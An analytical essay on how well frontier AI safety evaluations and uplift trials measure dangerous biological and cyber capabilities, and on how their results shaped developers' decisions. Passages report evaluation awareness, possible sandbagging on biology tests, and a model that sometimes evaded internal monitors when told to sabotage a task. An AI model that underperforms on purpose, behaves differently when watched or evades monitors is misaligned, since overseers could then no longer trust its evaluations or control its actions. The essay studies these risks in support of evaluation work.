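A negative result multiplies the odds that a model is over the threshold by (1 − sensitivity) ÷ specificity. With a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8, it divides the odds by eight. If poor elicitation lowers the sensitivity to 0.6, it only halves them, so a 50% chance falls to 33%. To reduce a 50% chance to 1.4%, a test with the same specificity would have to catch almost 99% of the models over the threshold.

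Developers run many tests, which helps if the tests err for different reasons. Two independent negative results at a sensitivity of 0.9 would reduce a 50% chance that a model has the capability to about 1.5%. But if the same poor prompts or missing tools cause both tests to miss the same models, the chance is still 11%, the same as after one negative result.

Published evaluations generally don't give the numbers needed for this calculation. If the starting chance is 50%, a negative result lowers it to 33% if the test's sensitivity is 0.6, and to about 1% if the sensitivity is 0.99. Readers who know only the score can't tell which of these is closer to the truth.

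Poor elicitation is a realistic possibility. In one of Anthropic's tests, the model analyses RNA sequences and designs new ones. People could spend two to three hours on it, while the model got two hours of tool use and a million tokens of text, which the outside commentary on Mythos 5.1 prices at $50. The commentary estimates that people had 2 to 10 times as many resources. Cost is a debatable basis for comparison, but Anthropic's own results also suggest that the basic test didn't bring out the model's full ability. Mythos 5.1 did better on every measure when it had 24 hours, twice as many tokens and eight graded reports on an earlier model's attempts. The commentary recommends that Anthropic publish how the score changes with more computing. The result would be much more reassuring if the score had stopped rising.

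Removing a model's refusals can also make an evaluation less accurate. Anthropic used an earlier version of Mythos 5.1 without safety training for its expert assessments, and suspects that this version showed some weaknesses more strongly than the final model. Those weaknesses were among its reasons for concluding that the model was below the threshold for new weapons. Anthropic found similar weaknesses in the final model, but says the problem modestly reduces its confidence.

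### What audits of published evaluations have found

Most audits examine what developers report about their tests, and few examine whether the tests are accurate. Good reporting can't establish accuracy, but outsiders need it to judge whether a low score came from a weak model or a weak test.

In 2025, the Future of Life Institute compared what eight companies reported about elicitation with the EU Code's Appendix 3.2. It found relevant details for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Anthropic reported results from five attempts at long virology tasks, and Google DeepMind gave its model 10 to 50 attempts in cybersecurity tests. OpenAI listed several techniques but didn't specify which evaluations used each one. The institute wrote "Not Mentioned" for the models from Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba. Those companies may have done elicitation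 work that they didn't describe, and some of the models came out before the Code did. But readers had no basis for treating a low score from any of the five as evidence that a model lacked a capability.

Reed and colleagues looked more closely at three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these partly because they were unusually detailed. They applied the checklist in *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), which covers what outsiders need to know about a chemical or biological benchmark. At least one report met 16 of 23 criteria fully or partly, but individual evaluations met fewer. The best-reported evaluation for o3 met 11 of 20 applicable criteria, the best for Opus 4 met 11 of 23, and the best for Gemini met 5 of 19.

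None of the three reports met the other seven criteria. They didn't include sample benchmark questions, full details of elicitation, or a description of which results would have changed the developer's conclusion. Anthropic published an alarm level for each test, but Reed and colleagues wanted developers to explain how different results would combine to change the overall finding.

The same complaint came up in November 2026, after Anthropic repeated its team exercise with Claude Mythos 5.2 and graders gave no team's report more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed that the model was probably below the threshold for new weapons, but asked what score would have put it above. Without an answer, readers can't tell whether 3 is far below the threshold or just short of it.

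A developer could meet every criterion in the checklist and still not know how accurate its test is, because the criteria don't include sensitivity or specificity. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a more recent paper on reporting, has a similar limit. It proposes a system for tracking how completely developers report evaluations, but leaves out whether a score is adequate for a safety threshold, because the criteria for adequacy vary by jurisdiction and use.

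Outside testing could provide some of the missing evidence, but developers often report it poorly too. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), system cards frequently mention outside evaluators without explaining their methods, and some analyses have found that reporting has become worse over time. Reed and colleagues, by contrast, thought model reports had become more detailed. Both could be right if the leading developers are publishing more pages while others publish little or nothing.

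Outsiders also don't always examine whether a test is valid. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one company at 25% for outside vetting of its evaluation methods, because the company asked for external input only "as deemed appropriate". The review recommends that outsiders validate the methods and not just supply information, which is right if the goal is evidence of accuracy.

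### Tests that no longer separate new models

A test that once distinguished dangerous models from harmless ones can stop doing so as models improve. Reed and colleagues give an example from the o3 report, where an easier test format hid a real improvement. On a version of the virology test where the model chooses a single answer, o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%. When SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, required models to find all the correct answers, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

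By late 2026, scores on the harder tests were also far above the expert baseline. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) reports a score of about 61% for OpenAI's model, compared with 21.6% for experts. A developer that uses the expert score as its alarm level will now get an alarm for every frontier model. It will miss no dangerous models, but it will also flag every harmless one, so the alarm can't show which models are dangerous.

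Small differences between the scores aren't very informative. When Anthropic recently updated its software for running the virology test, two models swapped places: Claude Opus 5 went from 59% to 55%, and Mythos 5 went from 56% to 59%. Anthropic doesn't consider these differences meaningful, and it is probably right. But a real improvement of three or four points would be just as easy to dismiss.

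SecureBio also found that GPT-6.2 Astra did slightly better than GPT-6 Astra on virology and human pathogens, and worse on molecular biology and highly specialised biology. It described these as mixed changes rather than a distinct step up. The model's biological ability may have changed little. The score of 61% on the virology test leaves plenty of room for improvement, but the questions that models still get wrong may not measure whatever would make the next model more dangerous.

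Comparing companies' results is harder still. Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026) found in *Model cards...collect ‘em all?* that developers often test different things, or use different versions, tools and settings for the same benchmark. They also found that scores on several familiar benchmarks were bunched near the top.

Anthropic has added harder tests for its threshold for new weapons, but Mythos 5.1 has already exceeded some of their alarm levels. On the RNA task, it beat at least three quarters of the 57 people who had taken the test. On another, it was better than a specialised biological model at predicting whether modified virus shells would assemble. Anthropic describes the skills in these tests as necessary but insufficient for the dangerous capability. If that is correct, a model that fails can't have the capability, but a model that passes might not have it either. The tests alone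 could have cleared a weaker model, but Anthropic had to rely on the experts for Mythos 5.1.

The same thing has happened outside biology. Anthropic says its most concrete tests of AI research tasks "have saturated", and gives this as one reason it is less confident than before that the risk from automated research is low.

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It can skew results in either direction. The model might behave better than it would in real use, deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge, or try harder than usual.

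Signs that models recognise when they are being tested have become more common. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models did. Its internal activity also appeared to largely distinguish tests from real use. Anthropic also examined Mythos 5.2's internal activity in transcripts from an automated behaviour audit. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that awareness of being tested appeared to shape a substantive choice in 43% of these transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

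These audits test how a model behaves, so the 43% doesn't apply directly to tests of biological knowledge. A model that knows it is taking a biology quiz will get a misleadingly low score only if it also answers worse than it can. Behaviour tests are more vulnerable because a model can skew the results just by acting more carefully when it thinks someone is watching.

The figure also doesn't show how much the behaviour changed, or whether it got better or worse. As cheema points out, Anthropic offers little or no estimate of either. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of all transcripts, and awareness prevents all misbehaviour in 43% of all transcripts. If the other 57% are representative of real use, the true rate is about 1.75%, which is worse than the measured rate but not drastically so. If awareness had the same effect in 90% of transcripts and the developer detected only half of these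 cases, the true rate would be 10%. Undetected awareness therefore matters, and Anthropic's August risk report lists among its limitations that awareness "may be more prevalent than we believe".

OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, has the same problem. It showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Its scores on some biology tests also fell slightly, and Mowshowitz worries that it may have been sandbagging, though the concern is mainly about sandbagging in general. The small drop is weak evidence of sandbagging, since scores on these tests vary anyway, but the scores can't rule it out either.

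Developers take the problem seriously. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance in its chapter on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Anthropic replied in June that awareness had so far had "only modest behavioral effects". A developer could test this by suppressing the internal signs of awareness, rerunning the same evaluation and comparing the results. If the model behaved the same way, a high rate of awareness would matter much less.

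### How developers allow for error

Developers allow for error in their tests. OpenAI treats its results as a lower bound on what a model can do, Google DeepMind sets its alert thresholds below the dangerous level, and Anthropic calls its automated biology tests "necessary but not sufficient" and adds expert assessments. These precautions are sensible, but developers who don't know their tests' error rates have to guess how much error to allow for.

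A better response is to rely less on negative results, because safeguards that are already running can still prevent harm if a test misses a dangerous capability. Anthropic says it can't be fully confident whether Mythos 5.1 crosses its threshold for known weapons, so it treats the model as if it does. It also restricts the model's help with research biology that could be misused, even though it concluded the model was below the threshold for new weapons. Anthropic kept these expanded safeguards for Claude Opus 5.5 in September. OpenAI was similarly cautious about Astra's cybersecurity abilities in August.

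This caution denies biologists with legitimate projects some of the model's help. It is much more disruptive at a threshold like OpenAI's Critical level, which can require a halt to development. A developer can add filters to every model that might help a novice, but it could not remain a frontier developer if it stopped work on every model that might be Critical. At that level, it has to trust some of its negative results, so it needs to know how often they are wrong.

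## Do uplift trials close the gap between capability and harm?

Uplift trials close part of the gap between capability and harm. They measure how much a model helps people with a task, which a benchmark can't do, but they end long before anyone could come to harm. The results also depend heavily on the task. Models from 2025 helped novices a great deal with written and computer-based biology tasks, but made little clear difference to whether novices finished laboratory work.

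In the standard design, researchers randomly assign people to work with or without a model, give both groups the same task and compare the results. People who choose to use a model may be keener or more skilled than people who don't, and might have done better anyway. Random assignment roughly evens out those differences, so the group without the model shows how the other group would have done without it.

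OpenAI's and Anthropic's thresholds for known weapons both concern this extra help, so a trial measures what they describe more closely than a benchmark does, at least for the task tested.

The EU Code lists human uplift studies as an example of a suitable method but doesn't require them. SB 53 and the RAISE Act leave the choice of tests to developers. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven companies and credited only Anthropic with running such a trial.

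### Planning on paper

Anthropic ran that trial before it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other groups also had a Claude model without its safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. The average score was 25% for the control group, 42% for people with Claude Sonnet 4, and 63% for people with Claude Opus 4, though every participant made critical errors.

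Anthropic divided the averages and got an uplift of 2.53 times for Opus 4. It had judged that an uplift of up to 2.8 times would keep the risk acceptable and that 5 times or more would add significant risk. It considered 2.53 too close to 2.8 to rule out the need for stronger protections. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes these protections as a precaution.

That caution was sensible, because the ratio is sensitive to small changes in the control group's average score. If that average had been 22.5% instead of 25%, the uplift would have been 2.8. Anthropic gives a margin of 13 points either side of the control average, so a difference of 2.5 points could easily be chance. With a control average of 25%, even perfect plans would have scored only four times as high, so no model could have reached the upper limit of 5 in this trial. Anthropic based its limits on its analysis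 of real attacks, and it acknowledges that text-based trials are "substantially weaker proxies" for them. It calls the trial "controlled" but doesn't explain how it assigned people to groups.

The UK government's AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that non-experts who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible virology protocol, compared with a group that used only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). The difference in success rates is a smaller multiple. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, 54% of the AI group would have, which is 2.7 times the rate.

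The effect also appears across a wider range of tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), 57 novices worked on biology questions and computer tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without them (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), and they beat experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores. The study randomly assigned 47 participants with technical backgrounds to a condition, but the other 10 alternated between conditions in a fixed order.

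Zhang and colleagues also found that the models often did better alone than novices did with the models' help. For a written test, a developer could therefore have learned at least as much about the danger by testing the model alone. A trial is more informative when the task includes something the model can't do itself.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Epoch AI, a research organisation, says that developers' tests arguably miss important physical bottlenecks, and that answering the strongest sceptics will probably take physical uplift studies. In the largest such study so far, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and paid them to attend 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025.

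The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use only the internet, with AI tools blocked. Everyone worked alone in an equipped laboratory on five tasks that together resembled building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers gave them goals but no instructions, and the staff who judged the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

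The main measure was completion of the three core tasks. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed them, a difference that could easily be chance (P = 0.759). The models may have helped with the easier work. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the internet group, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked.

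Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues combined the data from all the tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models may therefore have reduced people's chances of success somewhat or more than doubled them. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing the data, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

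Zhang and colleagues tested models of roughly the same generation and found a fourfold gain on computer-based tasks. Some of the difference must come from the tasks and the participants, but much of it probably comes from the laboratory work itself, because a novice who gets answers from a model still has to keep the cells alive.

### Hacking, and the newer models

A cybersecurity trial found a similar result, which physical skill can't explain. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that the research institute RAND ran for the UK AI Security Institute between September 2025 and January 2026. Half of the 157 participants had AI tools. AI's effects on completing a whole attack were mostly not statistically significant, and almost nobody finished the harder attacks with or without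 it. On the easiest attack, AI raised completion by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among people with technical backgrounds.

The models in that trial included GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. By September 2026, OpenAI's Astra had broken into hardened systems in expert-led tests. Repeating the trial with a model like that might mostly test whether a novice can start an agent and leave it running.

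Models have also improved on virology tests, but no one has reported results from a laboratory trial of the 2026 models on the scale of Hong and colleagues', and developers' own trials are much smaller. In June 2026, Anthropic compared seven chemists with PhDs who had Claude Mythos 5 with three who had only the internet. It reports significant uplift, but with three people in the control group, one unusually good or bad chemist can shift the comparison a lot.

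Anthropic also ran its crop-defence exercise with Mythos 5. Graders estimated that what the teams did in 16 hours would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI, but again there was no control group.

*RSP Evaluations* reports a virology trial of an earlier Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, in which the control group scored 0.27 on average and people with the model averaged up to 0.68. That is a ratio of about 2.5, nearly the same as for Opus 4 a year earlier. The tasks were different, so the similar ratios don't show that uplift has stopped growing.

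### What a null result can mean

There are at least four explanations for the laboratory result, and they have different implications for safety.

The models may have given little help with physical work. Participants both with and without the models rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because sterile technique is easier to copy from a video than to learn from text. Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with access also became somewhat less confident in the models, while those without access became more convinced that AI would have helped.

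Participants may instead have failed to use the models well. About 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failed experiment could have helped a model identify what went wrong. But people who used the models more heavily were not significantly more successful at growing cells. The UK institute reports that heavier users were more successful in its own laboratory studies, but it has not published figures. Neither comparison establishes whether heavier use helps, because people chose how much to use the models, and the most determined people may have both used them more and succeeded more often.

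The participants may also have known too little biology to benefit. The models often recommended incorrect DNA sequences and materials, which a novice couldn't easily recognise as wrong. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 gave more help to users with more expertise. If that holds generally, a trial of novices will miss the people AI helps most. The RAND trial is weak evidence of the opposite, since its novices seemed to gain more than its technical participants.

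Finally, the trial may have been too small. Hong and colleagues planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish the core tasks. With the low completion rates they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in completion from 6.6% to 13.2%, they would have needed roughly 250 to 300 people in each group, more than three times as many as they had. Easier tasks would also have helped, but they would have resembled the real work less.

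A pilot study, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), argues that because nobody currently uses these studies for "go/no-go" decisions, researchers should describe in detail how AI changes the way people work rather than seek statistical power or a single yes-or-no answer. Detailed description is useful, and the intermediate steps in Hong and colleagues' trial are a good example. But a developer has to decide whether its model is above or below a threshold, and to do that it needs to know how large an effect its trial could have missed. *STREAM (ChemBio)* recommends that developers report this.

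Null results also go out of date. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) mentions a 2023 experiment that found no significant difference between attack plans written with and without AI. Less than two years later, a similar trial by Anthropic found a large difference. Anthropic's 2024 laboratory pilot found no uplift, but it had only eight participants, the tasks were fairly basic, and the internet-only group did surprisingly well. A finding of high uplift stays valid longer because the next model is unlikely to be less helpful.

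### Software, where outcomes are visible

Software development is a useful comparison because researchers can observe both the task and its outcome. In METR's first randomised trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), 16 developers completed 246 tasks on projects they knew well, with AI use randomly allowed or forbidden for each task. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had made them faster, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI.

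The follow-up began in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimated that AI made returning developers 18% faster (between 38% faster and 9% slower) and new recruits 4% faster (between 15% faster and 9% slower). METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed had held back tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour.

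Uplift trials in general face this problem. The more useful a model becomes, the harder it is to find people who will work without it, and the people who gain most are the most likely to decline to take part. Asking people how much AI helps them is easier but much less reliable. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier gap between what people believed and what was measured, gave the lowest estimates of how much AI had increased the value of their work.

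Faster work doesn't necessarily lead to more finished products either. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers, comparing those who adopted AI tools with similar developers. The study wasn't randomised, but it covered far more people and followed their work much further. The tools raised coding activity by up to 180%. According to MIT Sloan, the developers started only 50% more projects and made 30% more releases. In app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found moderately more new apps but no increase in total use.

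They attribute the pattern to human bottlenecks, such as the work people still have to do before a release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that neither replaces the other well. In a standard economic model with that elasticity, unlimited AI effort raises output by only about 26% if AI and human effort start out equally important.

An attacker also faces bottlenecks, so a model that makes someone four times as accurate at computer-based tasks may raise their chance of a successful attack by much less. But even a 30% rise in the chance of a catastrophic attack would be very serious, and bottlenecks can disappear when AI takes over more of the work.

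### From uplift to harm

Even a perfect uplift trial can't measure whether a model would lead more people to attempt harm, because researchers recruit and pay the participants. Aguirre and colleagues found the strongest uplift for novices on the first questions of each attack, and suggest that AI gave them some mix of basic skills and motivation to continue. If 100 people a year attempt an attack and 5% succeed, a model that raises the success rate to 7% adds two successes a year. If the model also triples the number of people who try, it adds 16, and a trial that measured only the success rate would miss most of that increase.

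Trials also leave out steps. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials, and participants worked on separate tasks rather than one combined project. Small gains can compound over a longer process. If a project has three independent steps and a model makes success at each 1.4 times as likely, the project becomes about 2.7 times as likely to succeed. But if the model doesn't help with a step that almost everyone fails, the project will still almost always fail.

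Safeguards also make the results harder to interpret. Anthropic's planning trial and the laboratory trial used models without some or all of their safeguards, which is right for measuring capability but overstates how much help ordinary users would get. In the RAND trial, half of the participants with AI met refusals, so its results reflect both the models' capabilities and their safeguards. In Zhang and colleagues' study, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the safeguards. To estimate the risk that remains with safeguards in place, a developer would need to run the trial both with and without them.

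The laboratory trial did provide unusually good evidence of how its results affected people's beliefs. Beforehand, specialists and skilled forecasters predicted on average that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would finish the core tasks. In a post for METR (2026), one of the trial's authors reports that the outcome led several people to lower their estimates of the current risk somewhat. Developers' decisions lack this kind of before-and-after record, and the post doesn't show that anyone who decides on releases changed their mind.

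Such a trial is less likely to affect release decisions because it takes so long. The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, while companies typically plan to release a model a few days to a few weeks after training ends. Four new frontier models came out while it was running. The same author proposes running large trials about twice a year to check the faster benchmarks that developers run on each model, which would also give those benchmarks the reference standard they lack. But this works only if a company can still tighten its safeguards after release, which it can't do for a model that people have already downloaded.

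A trial may also matter less once safeguards are in place. Anthropic said in June 2026 that it may examine in less detail whether a model has crossed a threshold if the model already has the necessary protections, because the question is then "less load-bearing". For such a model, a finding of high uplift would support the company's existing decision to apply safeguards. A finding of low uplift could justify relaxing them, but only if the trial tested skilled users with a current model and was large enough to rule out a dangerous effect.

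## Have test results changed what developers do?

Test results have probably changed some decisions, but the published cases can't show how often. Between May 2025 and September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI added safeguards to several models after worrying results, and each restricted access to dangerous capabilities. In most of these cases, the company had already planned part of its response or had another reason for it. Both companies also rewrote their rules as their models approached the thresholds.

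### Anthropic's stronger protections for Claude Opus 4

In May 2025, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 as its first model under AI Safety Level 3 protections. These include classifiers, AI models that check users' requests and the model's answers and block help with biological weapons. They also include more than 100 security controls, mainly to stop criminals and other non-state groups from stealing the model.

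Anthropic couldn't rule out that Opus 4 had crossed the company's threshold for helping people with basic technical training. Its uplift trial was one reason for concern. Opus 4 also did clearly better than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on some weapons-related tasks, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tested before.

Anthropic called the protections precautionary, but its policy seems to have left it little choice. As Anthropic described the policy at the time, a model needed stronger protections unless the company had found it sufficiently far below the threshold.

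Opus 4 would probably have launched with these protections even if it had scored lower. After releasing Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic decided to apply them to its next frontier model whether or not it had established that the model needed them. It wanted to have the protections ready before they were necessary and to improve them through use. The tests of Sonnet 3.7 may therefore have mattered more than the tests of Opus 4. Sonnet 3.7 had improved somewhat on the weapons tasks, and Anthropic expected later models to approach or cross the threshold. But Anthropic could have made the same forecast from the general pace of progress.

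Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4 at about the same time as Opus 4, found that it didn't approach the threshold, and launched it without the new protections. But Anthropic might have treated the two models differently whatever they scored, because it had promised the protections for its most advanced model before it had results for either. The results mattered more for whether Opus 4 would keep the protections, since Anthropic said it might remove them if further testing showed that the model was below the threshold.

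### OpenAI's precautionary ratings

OpenAI made a similar decision in 2025, when it treated ChatGPT agent, and then the reasoning version of GPT-5, as having High capability in biology. It had no definitive evidence that GPT-5 could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it applied the safeguards that its framework requires before a High model's release. OpenAI had already announced in June 2025, as its models approached the High level, that it was strengthening safeguards and expanding its testing.

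In February 2026, OpenAI treated a model, GPT-5.3-Codex, as High in cybersecurity for the first time. Again, it couldn't rule out the capability. It gave GPT-5.4 Thinking the same rating in March and explained its reasoning more fully. According to the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), OpenAI had set an alarm level, or "canary threshold", for each of three kinds of test: hacking competitions, attacks on flawed web applications, and longer attacks on simulated networks. GPT-5.4 reached all three thresholds. OpenAI considered reaching them necessary but not sufficient for High capability, and applied the safeguards anyway.

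OpenAI's cybersecurity ratings are better evidence that tests affect decisions than the biology case, because the ratings changed when the scores did. GPT-5.2 Thinking and GPT-5.2-Codex succeeded in about half of the simulated network attacks, and OpenAI didn't treat them as High. GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded in 80% and GPT-5.4 in 73%, and OpenAI treated both as High. OpenAI also used its tests to conclude that GPT-5.4 was below High for AI self-improvement. But OpenAI's staff could probably have seen from ordinary use that the newer models were much better at hacking, and might have added safeguards without these tests.

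Precaution can also make later tests less important. By the time it released GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI was routinely treating its recent models as High in biology. If a company applies the same safeguards whenever it can't rule out a capability, and none of its tests could rule it out, the next result can't change whether it applies those safeguards. This policy may still be right, and tests could lead the company to strengthen the safeguards.

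### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that it wouldn't make Claude Mythos Preview generally available. In testing, the model had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic gave access to a small number of partners, including organisations that maintain important software, and allowed them to use the model only for defensive cybersecurity.

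Anthropic's policy didn't require the restriction. A footnote in the system card states that the decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements", and the card concludes that catastrophic risks remained low. Since no rule forced the restriction and it cost Anthropic general sales of its most capable model, the test findings are a plausible cause. The case is therefore fairly good evidence that tests can change a release decision, but little evidence that Anthropic's thresholds do.

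Anthropic was already being unusually careful before it finished testing the model. Early signs during training suggested that the model would be very capable, so for the first time the company held a 24-hour alignment review before letting staff use an early version widely. Staff began using it on February 24. Without the formal hacking tests, Anthropic would probably still have discovered the model's abilities, though perhaps after the release.

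The restriction only delayed public access to these capabilities. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* says the company developed its Claude Fable models to release "Mythos-level capabilities more broadly". The tests may therefore have led Anthropic to delay general release until it had built a version with more safeguards.

### Astra and the July incident

OpenAI's Astra is the most prominent case and one of the hardest to interpret, because on August 18 OpenAI gave two reasons for slowing its work. One was the July break-in at Hugging Face, which didn't involve Astra. The other was its finding in early August that it couldn't rule out Critical cybersecurity capability in Astra.

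The table lists the main steps and the reasons OpenAI gave for them. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for doing well on tasks.

| When | What OpenAI did | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately after the incident | Paused research runs in which frontier models could execute code or reach the internet | The incident |
| After the incident | Paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release | Both events on August 18, and the incident on September 1 |
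| August 7 | Paused Astra work that didn't meet stricter security rules, and began monitoring all Astra use involving tools | Astra's test results |
| By August 18 | Held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run | The need to check its safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment |
| August 28 | Restarted that run | New safety and security requirements were in place |
| September 3 | Released Astra broadly, with limited access to advanced cybersecurity functions | Its safeguards were sufficient for a Critical model |

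OpenAI would probably have paused its training for two weeks even if Astra had scored badly on every test. The August 7 steps are better evidence that the tests mattered, because they applied specifically to Astra and came the day after OpenAI concluded that it couldn't rule out the Critical level. But the incident had already made OpenAI tighten its security, so the company may have reacted more strongly to the same results than it would have in June.

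Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests that OpenAI may have been the first frontier developer to publicly delay a model over its hacking abilities. Those abilities explain some of the delay, and an incident explains at least part of it.

OpenAI's framework calls for a halt to development of a Critical model until the company has specified safeguards for it. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI planned to slow development until it had the right safeguards, as the framework required. But it paused only the Astra work that didn't meet its new security rules, which was defensible because it hadn't yet decided that Astra was Critical. On September 1, OpenAI announced both that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were good enough for release. By then it had restarted its largest run, for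 future versions of Astra.

The evidence for the Critical rating was mixed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra's first successful browser attack took 29 hours, but experts later found that this version of the browser lacked some of the usual defences. Astra then needed 12 more hours to succeed against the official release. Irregular, an outside security lab, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges in finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous frontier model. But Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. OpenAI could have relied on Irregular's results to avoid the Critical rating, and it deserves credit for not doing so.

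### What the Critical rating changed

OpenAI released Astra to the public two days later. For advanced cybersecurity work, it planned to give access to only a small group of testers at first, then expand access through Daybreak Blue, a programme for users who have verified their identity and do defensive work. Fortune (2026) described this as a change in OpenAI's launch strategy.

Some of these limits existed before the Critical rating. OpenAI asked both Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, which it rated only High, to create attacks that demonstrate a software flaw. Astra completed 2.4% of the requests with the standard access ordinary users have and 92% with Daybreak Blue. Sol completed 5% with standard access and 90% with Daybreak Blue.

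Other safeguards became much stronger. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's tests of cyber jailbreaks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also began monitoring outside users' sessions for signs that the model was acting without authorisation, using a system based on the one it runs internally. The incident and the Critical rating were both good reasons to do this, and either alone might have been enough.

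Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged the limits will block some legitimate work by agencies and businesses fixing their own vulnerabilities, and warned that its monitoring could interrupt work unrelated to cybersecurity. A company has little reason to accept these disruptions unless it takes the risk seriously, although after a public security incident it would also want to look careful.

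OpenAI released Astra despite one worrying result. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning, and could sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors when told to sabotage a task. This weakens one of the safeguards OpenAI relied on. OpenAI said these findings came largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra broke security and safety restrictions less often overall.

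### Changing the rules instead

Developers have also responded to more capable models by changing their rules. In April 2025, two months before it announced that its models were approaching the High level in biology, OpenAI rewrote its framework. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium" risk, but would now consider releasing a "high risk" model if it had taken appropriate steps to reduce the danger. The change was smaller than it sounds, because the old limit applied to the risk left after safeguards, while the new levels describe a model's capability. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the rewrite as a sharper focus on the most important risks, with stronger requirements for safeguards.

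Anthropic narrowed its Level 3 security standard on May 14, 2025, in what it called a minor revision. It first applied the standard to a model that same month. The standard had already exempted Anthropic from defending against theft by some highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The revision extended the exemption to sophisticated insiders in general.

*Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* raised a bigger objection. In 2023, Anthropic promised to define its fourth safety level by the time it reached the third, but its May 2025 policy didn't include a definition. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. Anthropic therefore wasn't breaking its current policy, but the episode shows that a promise about future models does little to bind a company that is free to rewrite it.

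In April 2026, Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview was below its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. It acknowledged that on "a very literal reading", Mythos Preview and many other models already gave "significant help" to the people the threshold described, because they made them more productive in general. Anthropic argued that this reading didn't match the danger it was worried about, so it applied the threshold's intended meaning, then revised the wording in May.

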